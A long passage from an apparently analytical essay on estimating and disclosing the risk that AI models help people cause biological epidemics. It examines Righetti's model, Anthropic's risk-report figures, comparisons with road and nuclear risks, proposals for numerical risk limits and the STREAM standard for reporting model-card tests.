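The laboratory success rates depend on how long an attacker would keep trying, which Righetti estimated from past bomb plots, terrorists' preparations for other attacks, and a survey. As a check, Righetti looked at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. Righetti concluded that about a third of attackers who put in a month of work would continue for three months, and about 8% for a year. An AI system that helped only the most persistent people would therefore add little to the total risk. To add much, it would have to help those who now give up within a few months.

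Righetti's estimate of a one-in-five chance that an attack becomes an epidemic rests largely on private conversations with experts. Righetti multiplied three judgements: a 40% chance that a suitable known design exists, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it, and an 80% chance that the outbreak then grows into an epidemic. This gives 16%, which Righetti rounded up to 20%. Survey answers on whether such a design exists clustered near zero and near 100%, and Righetti gave them little weight. That was sensible, because hardly any respondents would have agreed with the average.

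### Anthropic's figures for novel weapons

In February Anthropic called the chain of events leading to a catastrophe with a novel weapon "highly unlikely" without giving a number. Its August risk report included numbers. The table shows the three ranges Mowshowitz reports from it, followed by the result of multiplying them.

| Step | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| A given actor attempts to develop such a weapon | 1% | 10% |
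| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Somebody uses or releases the weapon within a decade | 5% | 20% |
| All three steps, for one actor | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| All three steps, for ten actors | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |

Anthropic's overall range was 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. The calculation gives both ends of that range if there are ten actors, so Anthropic presumably assumed about ten. The number of actors affects the result as much as any of the percentages, since twenty actors would double it.

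If each input is equally likely to lie anywhere between its two ends, and the three are independent, the average chance is 10 × 5.5% × 5.5% × 12.5%, or about 1 in 260 per decade. This is below the middle of the range, at about 75 times the low end and a fifth of the high end.

The assumed damage is also greater than in Righetti's model. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic expects such a weapon to do at least ten times the damage of COVID-19. Based on the lowest estimate of COVID-19 deaths that Anthropic cites, 7 million, that means at least 70 million deaths. The high end of the probability range, 1 in 50 per decade, is 0.2% a year, which gives 140,000 expected deaths a year. The low end gives 350. These figures cover the total risk, so a reader would need the same ranges for a world without Anthropic's models to find how much the models contribute.

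#### Are the steps independent?

Multiplying the three ranges is valid only if each one already accounts for the steps before it. Mowshowitz doubts that they do. He argues that states would be much more likely to attempt such a weapon if they expected to succeed, and that their chance of success depends on how much AI helps. A better model would then raise two of the three figures. He also asks how many attempts each actor can make.

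Multiplying averages could understate the risk tenfold, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose nine of the ten actors would never try and could not succeed, while the tenth has a 50% chance of trying and a 50% chance of success. The average chance of trying is 5%, and so is the average chance of success. Both averages are inside Anthropic's ranges, and with a 12.5% chance of use they give a risk of 1 in 320 per decade. But the true risk is 1 in 32, all of it from the tenth actor, and that is above Anthropic's high end. Anthropic avoids this mistake if its 1–10% for success describes only groups that make an attempt, although such groups would then have to be fairly incompetent.

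#### Is the high end too low?

Mowshowitz would put the risk above 0.2% a year even without AI, and he finds a figure that low suspicious given that Anthropic admits its threat model is especially uncertain. The range covers uncertainty about the inputs, but not the possibility that the list of steps or the number of actors could be wrong.

Some evidence supports his view of the first step. When Anthropic explained its narrower filters for Fable 5 in August, it cited an American intelligence assessment that several states likely maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. If several of about ten actors already have programmes, 1–10% looks low as the chance of an attempt. The figure can be right only if most of those programmes aren't trying to make something far worse than COVID-19. That may well be true, but the public knows very little about what secret programmes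 are doing.

The 5–20% figures for use are open to a similar objection. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic attributed most of this chance to deliberate use. He called the range "crazy low", especially for accidents. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes more than 80% of the risk from state weapons programmes to accidental or unauthorised release, because such programmes have had many accidents. That is one person's judgement, but the risk of an accident also accumulates over time. A programme with a 3% chance of a serious release each year would have a 26% chance of at least one over a decade.

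These objections make it hard to accept the top of Anthropic's range as an upper limit. Publishing the ranges was still a clear improvement on saying "highly unlikely", because Mowshowitz could say exactly which figures he disputed.

### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters about AI and biological risk. According to Longterm Wiki's article *Bioweapons*, the specialists estimated that AI capabilities raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. They also thought safeguards could bring it nearly back to 0.3%.

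A fivefold rise is close to Righetti's sevenfold rise, but the two results are not independent because Righetti drew on the same survey for several inputs. Righetti also counted only lone attackers, which may be one reason that estimate has a lower starting point.

Forecasts like these have a mixed record. People who forecast the results of the eight-week laboratory trial expected AI to help far more than it did. Theirs is one of the few relevant predictions anyone has been able to check. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Insurgents in Iraq set off bombs containing chlorine from 2006, so whether those experts were right depends on what counts as an attack. Righetti also notes that two researchers who used similar models of nuclear terrorism reached very different conclusions.

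The forecasts are still useful. A lab that rates the risk as low is also making a forecast, and a numerical forecast from several dozen people is easier to challenge than a one-word rating chosen inside the company.

### Why better evidence is slow to arrive

Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. People who study hacking can learn from a huge sample of successes and failures. With so few biological attacks to study, researchers can't easily tell whether a lack of knowledge or something else stops people from carrying them out.

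The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet its deadliest modern biological attack, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. This is good evidence that very few trained biologists want to commit mass murder. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if AI gave similar skills to millions of other people, because those people have never had the skills to misuse.

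The dispute over practical skill affects the formula because, if hands-on skill is the main obstacle, p₁ stays close to p₀ however well a model answers questions. Better laboratory trials could narrow the dispute, but they would not show how many people want to carry out an attack.

Experience won't quickly reveal the size of the risk either. If Righetti's figure of 0.15% a year is right, the chance of a decade without such an epidemic is 98.5%. If AI has already raised the risk to 1.05% a year, that chance is still 90%. Ten years without an epidemic would be likely in both cases, so they would barely help distinguish the two. Fifty such years would be only modestly more informative, since their chances would be 93% and 59%. Airlines can learn from many small failures before a crash, but the first clear sign that a lab had underestimated this risk might be an epidemic.

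Data on attempted misuse could provide earlier feedback. But Anthropic chose the cases in its September threat report because they were notable and novel, so they can't show how many people try. Labs could help by regularly publishing how many accounts they had banned for serious attempts at weapons work and how many conversations they had searched, though these counts would still miss people who hid their purpose.

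### What "very low" could mean

Other fields define such phrases numerically, but their definitions differ. The UN's climate panel uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10%. In European medicine leaflets, a "very rare" side effect affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 people. A reader who applied the wrong definition to a risk report could misjudge the probability by a factor of 1,000.

None of the leading labs appears to attach probabilities to its verbal risk levels, so Mowshowitz's doubts about strict definitions seem justified. Labs and lawmakers have done more to define the size of the harm than its probability. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk", and Anthropic (2026) follows that wording in a proposal for legislation. The law sets numerical thresholds for deaths and damage but doesn't quantify "material".

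In August, Anthropic called the biological risk low but not negligible, and its figures for novel weapons work out to a probability of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 a year. "Low" therefore seems to cover probabilities that differ by a factor of 400. "Very low" should mean a smaller probability, but Anthropic used it in February for known weapons, which would do less damage, so the term may partly reflect the smaller damage.

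The lack of a scale also makes changes hard to interpret. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned AI from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Its estimate could have risen by half or by a factor of twenty. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", so the change may mostly reflect less confidence in those arguments. The rating for known weapons changed after the discovery of the missing filters, but readers can't tell how much that discovery raised the estimated risk.

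Governments are more specific about similar dangers. Britain's National Risk Register sorts threats into bands of likelihood and impact, and Righetti thinks the imagined AI would move lone-attacker epidemics into a higher-risk category. A lab could publish a short table of similar bands. "Very low" might mean less than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that its models cause an attack killing at least 10,000 people, and "low" might mean less than 1 in 1,000. Under those definitions, Righetti's scenario, which adds about 9 in 1,000 a year, would not count as low. The lab would often be unsure which band was right, and could then give a range.

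## Can this risk be compared with everyday hazards?

A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 means little to most people until they can compare it with a familiar risk, such as driving. The leading labs don't appear to compare the risk of a weapons catastrophe with driving, flying or household chemicals in their model cards. In its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI calls the risk of malicious use "low" and writes that its safeguards remove most of it. A reader can't tell from this how large the remaining risk is.

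Labs compare their models with an internet search to measure how much help people get, not to estimate how many people might die. Anthropic also uses COVID-19 to show how much damage an attack could do, but doesn't compare how likely the two are.

Most comparisons of the risk itself come from outside the labs. Righetti puts the present risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker far below other public health priorities. If AI raised that risk to tens of thousands of expected deaths a year, Righetti would want "action, but not overreaction". Righetti gives the example of seat belts, which made cars safer without a ban on driving. The example is about policy, and it holds even if the risks from epidemics and driving differ greatly in size.

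### A worked example

Righetti's headline estimate of 12,000 additional expected deaths a year is for a hypothetical AI system without safeguards, not a model on sale. Spread across the world's roughly 8.2 billion people, that is an extra risk of about 1 in 680,000 per person a year. The World Health Organization estimates that road crashes kill about 1.19 million people a year, which is a risk of about 1 in 6,900, or about 100 times as high.

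The calculated risk depends heavily on the population used. If someone mistook the 12,000 for an American figure and divided it by 340 million people, they would get 1 in 28,000, and the risk would look 24 times as large.

The ratio of 100 also depends on which of Righetti's figures one uses.

| Figure | Expected deaths a year | Yearly risk per person | Share of road deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk with AI, low end of the 90% range | 1,200 | 1 in 6.8 million | 0.1% |
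| Headline increase | 12,000 | 1 in 680,000 | 1% |
| Increase in probability × average deaths in an epidemic | 22,500 | 1 in 360,000 | 2% |
| Increase if AI also helps to find new viruses | 50,000 | 1 in 160,000 | 4% |
| Total risk with AI, high end of the 90% range | 305,000 | 1 in 27,000 | 26% |
| Road crashes | 1.19 million | 1 in 6,900 | 100% |

Every row is below the figure for road deaths, so Righetti's model supports the claim that this kind of attack would, on average, kill fewer people than cars do. But the model covers only lone attackers and very small groups, so a comparison for all misuse of AI would have to add states, larger groups and other weapons.

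### What the average hides

Hardly any year would have 12,000 deaths. In Righetti's scenario, about 99 years in 100 pass without such an epidemic starting, but one that does start kills 2.5 million people on average.

If the yearly chances stay at Righetti's figures, a child who lives to 80 faces an extra risk of about 1 in 8,500 of dying in such an epidemic (80 / 680,000). But the chance of at least one such epidemic in that lifetime rises from 11% without AI to 57% with it (1 − 0.9985⁸⁰ and 1 − 0.9895⁸⁰).

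### Why driving is an imperfect comparison

The world total for road deaths is partly estimated, because many countries keep poor records, but it is based on a huge number of police reports and death certificates. Nobody has ever recorded a death from an AI-assisted epidemic, and the top of Righetti's range is about 250 times the bottom. Comparing a modelled risk with a counted one can still be worthwhile, because decision-makers may otherwise ignore the modelled risk, but they need to see the range as well as the central figure.

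Most road deaths are also independent of one another, so the total changes little from year to year, whereas epidemic deaths are concentrated in time. That concentration does extra damage, even for someone who considers 2.5 million deaths equally bad in one year or spread over a century. According to an estimate quoted in Anthropic's February report, COVID-19 cost the world $13.8 trillion in output, or $1 million to $2 million per death. Righetti values a life at about $8.75 million and leaves lost output out of the headline cost of $100 billion a year. Including it would raise that cost by only roughly 12% to 23%. Righetti's average also excludes any disaster from which society could not recover, which would be a much bigger omission.

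People choose to drive, but they don't choose to be exposed to an epidemic. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the risks Americans accepted with the benefits they received. He concluded that they tolerated roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them. If that ratio applied here, people would tolerate a risk from epidemics only one thousandth as large as the risk from driving, so a risk one hundredth as large would be ten times too high.

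However, many road victims didn't choose their risk either. More than a quarter are pedestrians or cyclists, and their deaths alone are nearly 30 times Righetti's headline increase. Later researchers also disputed Starr's ratio. It describes how much risk people have put up with, which may be more or less than they should.

The people at risk may also not be the people who benefit. Someone who has never used a chatbot could die in an epidemic that a chatbot made possible. Anthropic concluded in February that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because the work keeps the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things. Some of those benefits, such as new medicines, could reach people who never use AI. But most of AI's benefits don't depend on leaving its dangerous abilities without safeguards, so the comparison should include only the benefits that safeguards would remove.

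*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause $100 billion to $1 trillion in expected damage a year. At the essay's values of $1 million to $10 million per life, that implies about 100,000 deaths a year, or one twelfth of road deaths. To justify the damage, open release would have to raise world output by 0.1% to 1% more than closed release of the same models. The essay expresses doubt that the benefits are that large.

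Road risk is fairly stable, with deaths worldwide falling by only about 5% between 2010 and 2021, but an AI company may launch several models in a year. Ratings can change quickly even without a new model, as Anthropic's did after it found the gap in its filters. Anyone who publishes a comparison should therefore date it and repeat it when models or safeguards change.

The last difference is that attackers, unlike everyday hazards, adapt. If a filter blocks them, they can look for another route. They also copy one another. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and that half of the attackers were individuals with no connection to a group. One successful biological attack might make another more likely. The lifetime calculation above would then be wrong, because it treats each year separately. Adaptation can also reduce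 the biological risk, because somebody who finds biology too hard may turn to explosives. COVID-19 does not seem to have made Islamic State or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons.

### Dread and annual deaths

These differences help explain why people often reject comparisons based on average deaths. In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first and motor vehicles second, while a group of risk experts ranked motor vehicles first and nuclear power twentieth.

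The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths. The other groups knew that nuclear power killed few people in a normal year, but they also considered how bad an accident could be. Slovic later found that such judgements depend mainly on dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is strongest when a hazard is uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and unfair in whom it harms. Unfamiliarity is strongest when a hazard is new and its effects are delayed or hard to see. An epidemic that someone started with AI's help would score high on both, while driving would score low.

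Some of this reaction is reasonable, because people who worry about catastrophe or unfairness are responding to real features of a hazard that an average leaves out. But dread can also lead people to make themselves less safe. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 extra road deaths over the next year.

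That case also shows that comparing average deaths works well when people are choosing between two risks, such as flying and driving. Nobody has to choose between driving and releasing an AI model without safeguards. Car crashes would kill the same number of people whether or not the model was released, so a finding that driving is more dangerous doesn't show that the release is acceptable.

Comparisons can help governments decide how to spend a limited budget. Natural pandemics are a better comparison than driving because they also kill many people at once, and some of the same defences work against both risks. If COVID-19 were the only pandemic in a century, its 7 to 13 million deaths would average 70,000 to 130,000 a year. Righetti's 12,000 is between 9% and 17% of that. A health ministry might reasonably conclude that natural outbreaks deserve more money, and that vaccines and disease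 surveillance are especially good value because they help with both. But it should also consider how much each measure would reduce the risk. A smaller risk can deserve attention first if it is cheap to reduce, and filters on a few companies' models may be cheaper than preventing natural outbreaks.

### The Reactor Safety Study

American regulators once tried to reassure people about nuclear power by comparing its risks with everyday hazards. Their Reactor Safety Study, published in October 1975, estimated the probability of nuclear accidents that had not yet happened. The researchers identified the sequences of failures that could release radiation and estimated how likely each failure was.

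The executive summary put the yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a motor vehicle accident. It estimated that, with 100 reactors running, an accident that killed 1,000 or more people was about as likely as a meteorite strike that did, at 1 in a million a year. According to the press release, nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) later quoted this claim in a statement sent to Congress.

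After Congressman Morris Udall raised concerns about the study and its summary, the commission set up a review group in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group reported in September 1978. It praised the general method and called the study a substantial advance, but could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It thought that the study had "greatly understated" their margins of error, for three reasons:

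- There was too little data on many of the failures.
- Some of the statistical methods were questionable.
- The researchers could not put numbers on common-cause failures, in which a single fault disables several protections at once.

AI safeguards can also have common-cause failures. On the platforms that Anthropic's contractors used, one setting had switched off both the filters and the logging. Anyone who had estimated the chance of both failing by multiplying their separate chances of failure would have badly underestimated it.

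Lewis's group also thought the summary could make reactors seem too safe compared with other risks. Lewis told the commission that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe, and that it should not have been attached to the study.

On 18 January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. Days later, the presenter of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television broadcast *Nuclear Reactors* described this as an admission that some of the reassurance the government "had been peddling" was unfounded. That was a fair description of the summary but unfair to the rest of the study. The commission explained in a letter that month, since released (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2024), that it had not withdrawn its support for the study itself.

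The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted its staff to use such methods more, where there was enough data. Staff could use them to rank possible accidents or compare two designs, because an error that affects both sides of a comparison may largely cancel out. If they compared reactors with other hazards, they had to show the wide range of uncertainty and point out how hard it is to be confident in estimates "well below the values set by experience".

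Ten weeks after the commission's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident began with a minor fault and became serious because a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The 1975 study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had focused on. Its ranking of dangers was therefore useful, even though its estimate of the overall probability was unreliable.

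Models of AI risk probably have the same strengths and weaknesses. The claim that the risk in Righetti's scenario is one hundredth of the risk from driving depends on the overall probability. A lab that put that claim at the top of a model card would repeat the mistake made in 1975.

### From comparisons to limits

The commission later made better use of everyday hazards, to decide how much risk to allow. Under its 1986 safety goals, the average risk of dying promptly in a reactor accident for people living near a nuclear plant should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. Their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of their fatal cancer risk from all other causes. An average American's yearly chance of dying in an accident was then about 5 in 10,000, so the first limit was about 1 in 2 million a year.

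Righetti's headline increase of 1 in 680,000 is about three times that limit. It can therefore look reassuring compared with the risk of driving but unacceptable by the standard for nuclear plants. The nuclear limit is much stricter because it is meant to keep a new hazard from adding noticeably to people's existing risks, rather than just keep it below the largest of them.

But a limit on the risk per person works poorly for a danger that affects everyone. Few people live next to a given reactor, so 1 in 2 million means very few expected deaths. Applied to 8.2 billion people, the same limit would allow about 4,100 deaths a year. A hazard can therefore be tiny for each person and still be intolerable for society. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a paper on nuclear precedents for AI, cites Starr's distinction between individual and societal risk, which often conflict.

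Engineers plot societal risk as a curve of frequency against deaths. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, and the height of the curve shows how often to expect an event that kills at least that many people. Suppose one hazard causes 100 accidents a year with one death in each, while another has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing a million people. Both average 100 deaths a year, but the first curve is high and stops at one death, while the second is very low and extends to a million.

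A similar graph of roads and AI would show that roads are worse at low death tolls and AI is worse at high ones. Fatal crashes happen every day, but no crash has come close to killing 10,000 people. In Righetti's scenario, the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills at least that many is 1.05%.

Regulators can draw a limit on the same graph. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has suggested that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single industrial site is intolerable if its yearly chance exceeds 1 in 5,000. If events with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, the limit for 10,000 deaths is 1 in a million. Righetti's scenario adds 9 in 1,000, or 9,000 times that limit.

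The British limit is for one factory and was never meant for a worldwide hazard, so the comparison doesn't prove that the AI risk is 9,000 times too high. Even Righetti's estimate for a world without AI, 0.15%, is 1,500 times the limit. Regulators would need to choose a different number for AI, but they could use the same kind of graph. To draw it, they would have to state how much rarer a disaster must be as it gets larger, which a figure for average deaths doesn't show.

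### Proposals for numerical limits on AI risk

Several recent papers recommend that AI companies or their regulators set such a limit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes that society's tolerance for AI risk should eventually be a number that combines probability and severity. Until that is practical, a company could describe a level of harm in words and attach a maximum probability to it. For example, it might accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an epidemic on the scale of COVID-19. The paper found that no AI developer had explicitly set a limit of this kind.

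Its model is aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures, which would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely, to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. One aircraft flying nonstop would take about 114,000 years to reach that total. The regulator sets this limit, so manufacturers can't choose a looser one.

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' policies, gave one developer 7% for setting a risk tolerance. That company's threshold described a model that would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. Readers can learn from this which ability worries the company, but not how likely a disaster must be before it would hold a model back. The assessment recommends that companies state the maximum acceptable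 risk for each type of danger separately from the capability threshold, preferably as a probability and an amount of harm. Readers could then ask whether the threshold is low enough to keep the risk within that limit.

The practice had changed little by April 2026, when *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reported that developers still relied mainly on capability thresholds, and increasingly on marginal risk, measured against different baselines. It contrasts this with established industries, where companies may have to reduce safety risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that principle, a company that meets a numerical limit must still take any further precaution whose cost is reasonable for the benefit. Extending existing filters to the contractors' platforms was presumably such a precaution, so Anthropic should have taken it even if the risk had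 truly been "very low".

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* warns that without a socially accepted level of risk, people who want faster adoption can use the logic of an arms race instead. A numerical limit would make that harder, because a government that wanted to relax it during a race would have to do so openly. But a number can give false confidence, as it did in 1975, so the details of the rule matter.

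Aviation's risk limit applies to each hour of flight, while an AI limit could apply to a model, a company or the whole industry. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* defines risk tolerance as the total risk that society accepts from AI systems, so somebody would have to divide it among the companies.

The rule must also specify which estimate to use when the risk is uncertain. If the limit were a 1% yearly chance of an epidemic, a company and its critics could both cite Righetti's range (0.15% to 12.75%) in their favour. The nuclear safety goals of 1986 resolved this by using the mean, which gives weight to unlikely but very bad cases.

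## What is left out, and who can check the rest?

A limit on risk does little good if nobody outside the company can tell whether a model meets it. Outsiders can judge a claim from the details the company publishes or rely on a reviewer who has seen the unpublished evidence. Neither method works well yet for conclusions about novel weapons.

### What a card should state

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting automated chemical and biological tests. The team included people from METR, SecureBio and GovAI, and it consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard is a checklist of 28 items in six groups. At most 23 items apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as those for tests marked by people and those for tests marked by a program.

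| Group | What the card should state | What a reader can't judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The ability and threat model behind the test, the result that would rule a danger in or out, and an example question with an answer | Whether the test has much to do with making a weapon |
| Construction and marking | The number and type of questions, where the marking criteria came from, who or what did the marking, and whether markers agreed | How hard the test is and how far to trust the marks |
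| Elicitation | The exact version of the model, the safeguards running during the test, and the prompts, tools and budget | Whether a low score reflects the model or a weak effort by the testers |
| Performance | Average or best scores, the number of runs, the margin of error, and results under other conditions | Whether two models really differ |
| Comparison | How the company found its human experts, how they scored, and how their test differed from the model's, or another point of comparison | Whether a score is impressive |
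| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, the results that would have overturned it, forecasts for the near future, the time allowed for interpretation before launch, and any notable disagreements | Whether the evidence could have changed the verdict |

Some of these seemingly minor items can change what a score means. On a test with 33 questions, a model that gets 80% right in the long run could score from about 66% to 94% by luck. If a model reaches a threshold on one attempt in three, the best of five attempts will reach it 87% of the time (1 − (2/3)⁵). Anthropic's best-of-five score for Claude Opus 4.6 on a long virology task therefore can't be compared directly with an average.

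The budget for a test matters too. Six days after publishing its Claude Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic corrected the card to say that one test had no token limit, rather than a limit of a million. If Anthropic had not published Mythos 5.1's budget for the RNA task, MCNAIR could not have argued that it was too small.

The items on interpretation are harder for a company to satisfy. If a company states in advance which result would change its mind, it can't easily explain that result away later. The time allowed for interpretation matters because, as McCaslin and colleagues note, company staff and outside testers often work under intense pressure before a launch.

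STREAM grades how well a company reports a test, not how good the test is, so a clear account of a useless test could get full marks. The first version also leaves out human trials and red teaming, apart from some preliminary guidance on trials in an appendix. That is a large omission now that the CB-2 verdicts depend on expert exercises. Ho and Berg had found that automated tests were the only ones whose published results readers could clearly interpret. STREAM therefore calls for more detail on the tests that model cards already reported most clearly.

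### How three cards compared in 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used STREAM to grade the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these cards between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so a low grade doesn't mean a company ignored the standard. The cards were among the most detailed of the time. Some other companies had published no card for their leading models.

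For most tests, two of the three graders graded the card separately. All three then settled any differences and invited the companies to object. All three had helped to write STREAM, and people who had not might read some items differently. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that the grading took some subjective judgement.

OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 items that applied to its written protocol questions, but only 8 of 22 for a set of longer questions on biological risk. Its results on the Virology Capabilities Test show how a missing explanation can mislead readers. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so a reader would conclude that OpenAI's models had not improved. On the harder standard version, which SecureBio ran later, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method,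 which came out after the card, but it could have warned that the easier version might have reached its ceiling. It had explained a similar change to its protocol questions very clearly.

Anthropic met at most 11 of the 23 items for any test. One of its tests was a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. Readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project, or whether a good answer was a general summary or a detailed procedure. Anthropic could have made both clear by publishing one example question with the dangerous parts removed.

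Google met at most 5 of 19. It compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it was good. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, the model was ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the other three. One of these comparisons favours the model, because the experts took the harder version of the Virology Capabilities Test and Gemini took the easier one. Google also published its first card for the model late, about three weeks after it released an experimental version to the public in March 2025.

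The companies could have filled some of these gaps by copying one another. Google gave a margin of error for the virology test but no human scores, while Anthropic and OpenAI gave human scores but no labelled margin of error. Counting the best card for each item, the companies together met 16 of the 23 items at least partly, including eight fully.

None of the three cards met the other seven, which included giving example questions, describing elicitation in full, and stating what results would have changed the company's conclusion. These gaps are serious when a card concludes that risk is low, because readers can't tell whether a low score is reassuring or whether any score would have led to a different conclusion.

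### What the labs publish now

By late 2026 the leading labs were publishing more than they had in spring 2025, but in very different forms.

| Developer and model | Where the weapons results are | What readers get | What they lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | About 16 pages of a card of more than 200, with the safeguards argument in risk reports | Scores, the experts' rating scales, and the budget for the RNA task | A rule for turning the evidence into a verdict |
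| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | The card | Scores, thresholds, and scores with refusals counted both ways | A way to repeat the tests that use unpublished data |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | A separate framework report | Short findings on all four kinds of weapon | Most of the detail behind the outside testers' ratings |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | A short card | Scores on public tests next to human scores | A score at which xAI would call the model dangerous |
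| Reflection AI, Beam | A technical report | The set-up and results of a 20-person trial | A group that worked without AI |

Longer model cards do not reliably let readers check more. Anthropic's expert exercises are the most informative evidence any of these companies has published on novel weapons, but nobody else can repeat them. Although xAI published much less, it used public tests that other researchers can run on other models to compare scores.

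OpenAI's September card would probably do better on several STREAM items than its card for o3, because it explains where many of its thresholds came from. Readers can also see from those thresholds roughly what result would have worried the company.

The labs also differ in what they reveal about safeguards. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 comparison, found that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable outline of their filters and decent evidence that the filters were robust. Google DeepMind gave almost no information about safeguards in its report and did not mention that it used filters to block bad answers. xAI wrote that it had "deployed filters" but not what they did or how well they worked. All four companies were by then relying on safeguards to keep the risk acceptable, so readers had to accept the most important part of Google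 DeepMind's and xAI's arguments without evidence.

A model card with little detail does more harm when the model is open-weight because, as McCaslin and colleagues note, releasing the weights is often irreversible. If outside experts later find a flaw in the tests, the company can't add filters or withdraw the model.

### How far does the security reason reach?

Companies withhold details of weapons-related model tests because they could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues accept this and recommend that a company leave the sensitive details out of the card, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the card. Reed and colleagues counted an item as met if a company had done this.

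Security clearly justifies withholding hazardous questions, the model's answers to them, and any prompts that bypassed its refusals. It doesn't justify withholding how many experts sat on a panel, how many attempts the model had, or what score would have changed the verdict, because an attacker gains nothing from knowing them. Scores for individual topics are a harder case, since they could show an attacker which model to use for each part of a project.

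In its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic said it had redacted some text to prevent misuse and some because it was commercially sensitive. METR and an internal review team saw all the redacted text and could comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. This is a good arrangement because a company has an interest in calling embarrassing facts commercially sensitive. According to a Benzinga article carried by Webull, Anthropic's policy now requires it to disclose any redactions in its public risk reports. Readers would learn more if it also marked whether each redaction was made for security or commercial reasons.

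Test designers have another reason for secrecy, because training a model on the questions makes its later scores worthless. Anthropic's August risk report shows how easily this happens. The company repeatedly trained models on published transcripts from one of its experiments, although the original files carried a marker that should have kept them out. According to Mowshowitz, other people had copied the files before Anthropic added the marker, and the company had set up its own filters wrongly for several generations of models. This risk is a good reason to keep a test private, but publishing one question out of 33 would spoil only that question, and the company could drop it from the score.

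The same report includes an unusual check on redactions, in which Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to its internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The model took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web. Its review called the section it examined candid and largely faithful, but criticised the complete redaction of an incident that it rated among the most informative about how Anthropic's models behave, arguing that Anthropic could have published a version without the sensitive details. The review also revealed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the rating for misaligned AI, the kind of disagreement that companies should report under STREAM.

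Anthropic published the review and called the criticisms fair, but kept the incident secret. A Claude model is hardly independent of Anthropic, a limitation noted in the review. Still, a reviewer with that much access can find omissions that outside readers can't, and companies face no technical obstacle to giving a trusted person similar access.

### Models that never launch

A company publishes a model card when it launches a model, so a model that only its own staff use may never get one. The public learned of two such models from Anthropic's August risk report. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos 5, and Model 2 was somewhat more capable. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported its existence as news.

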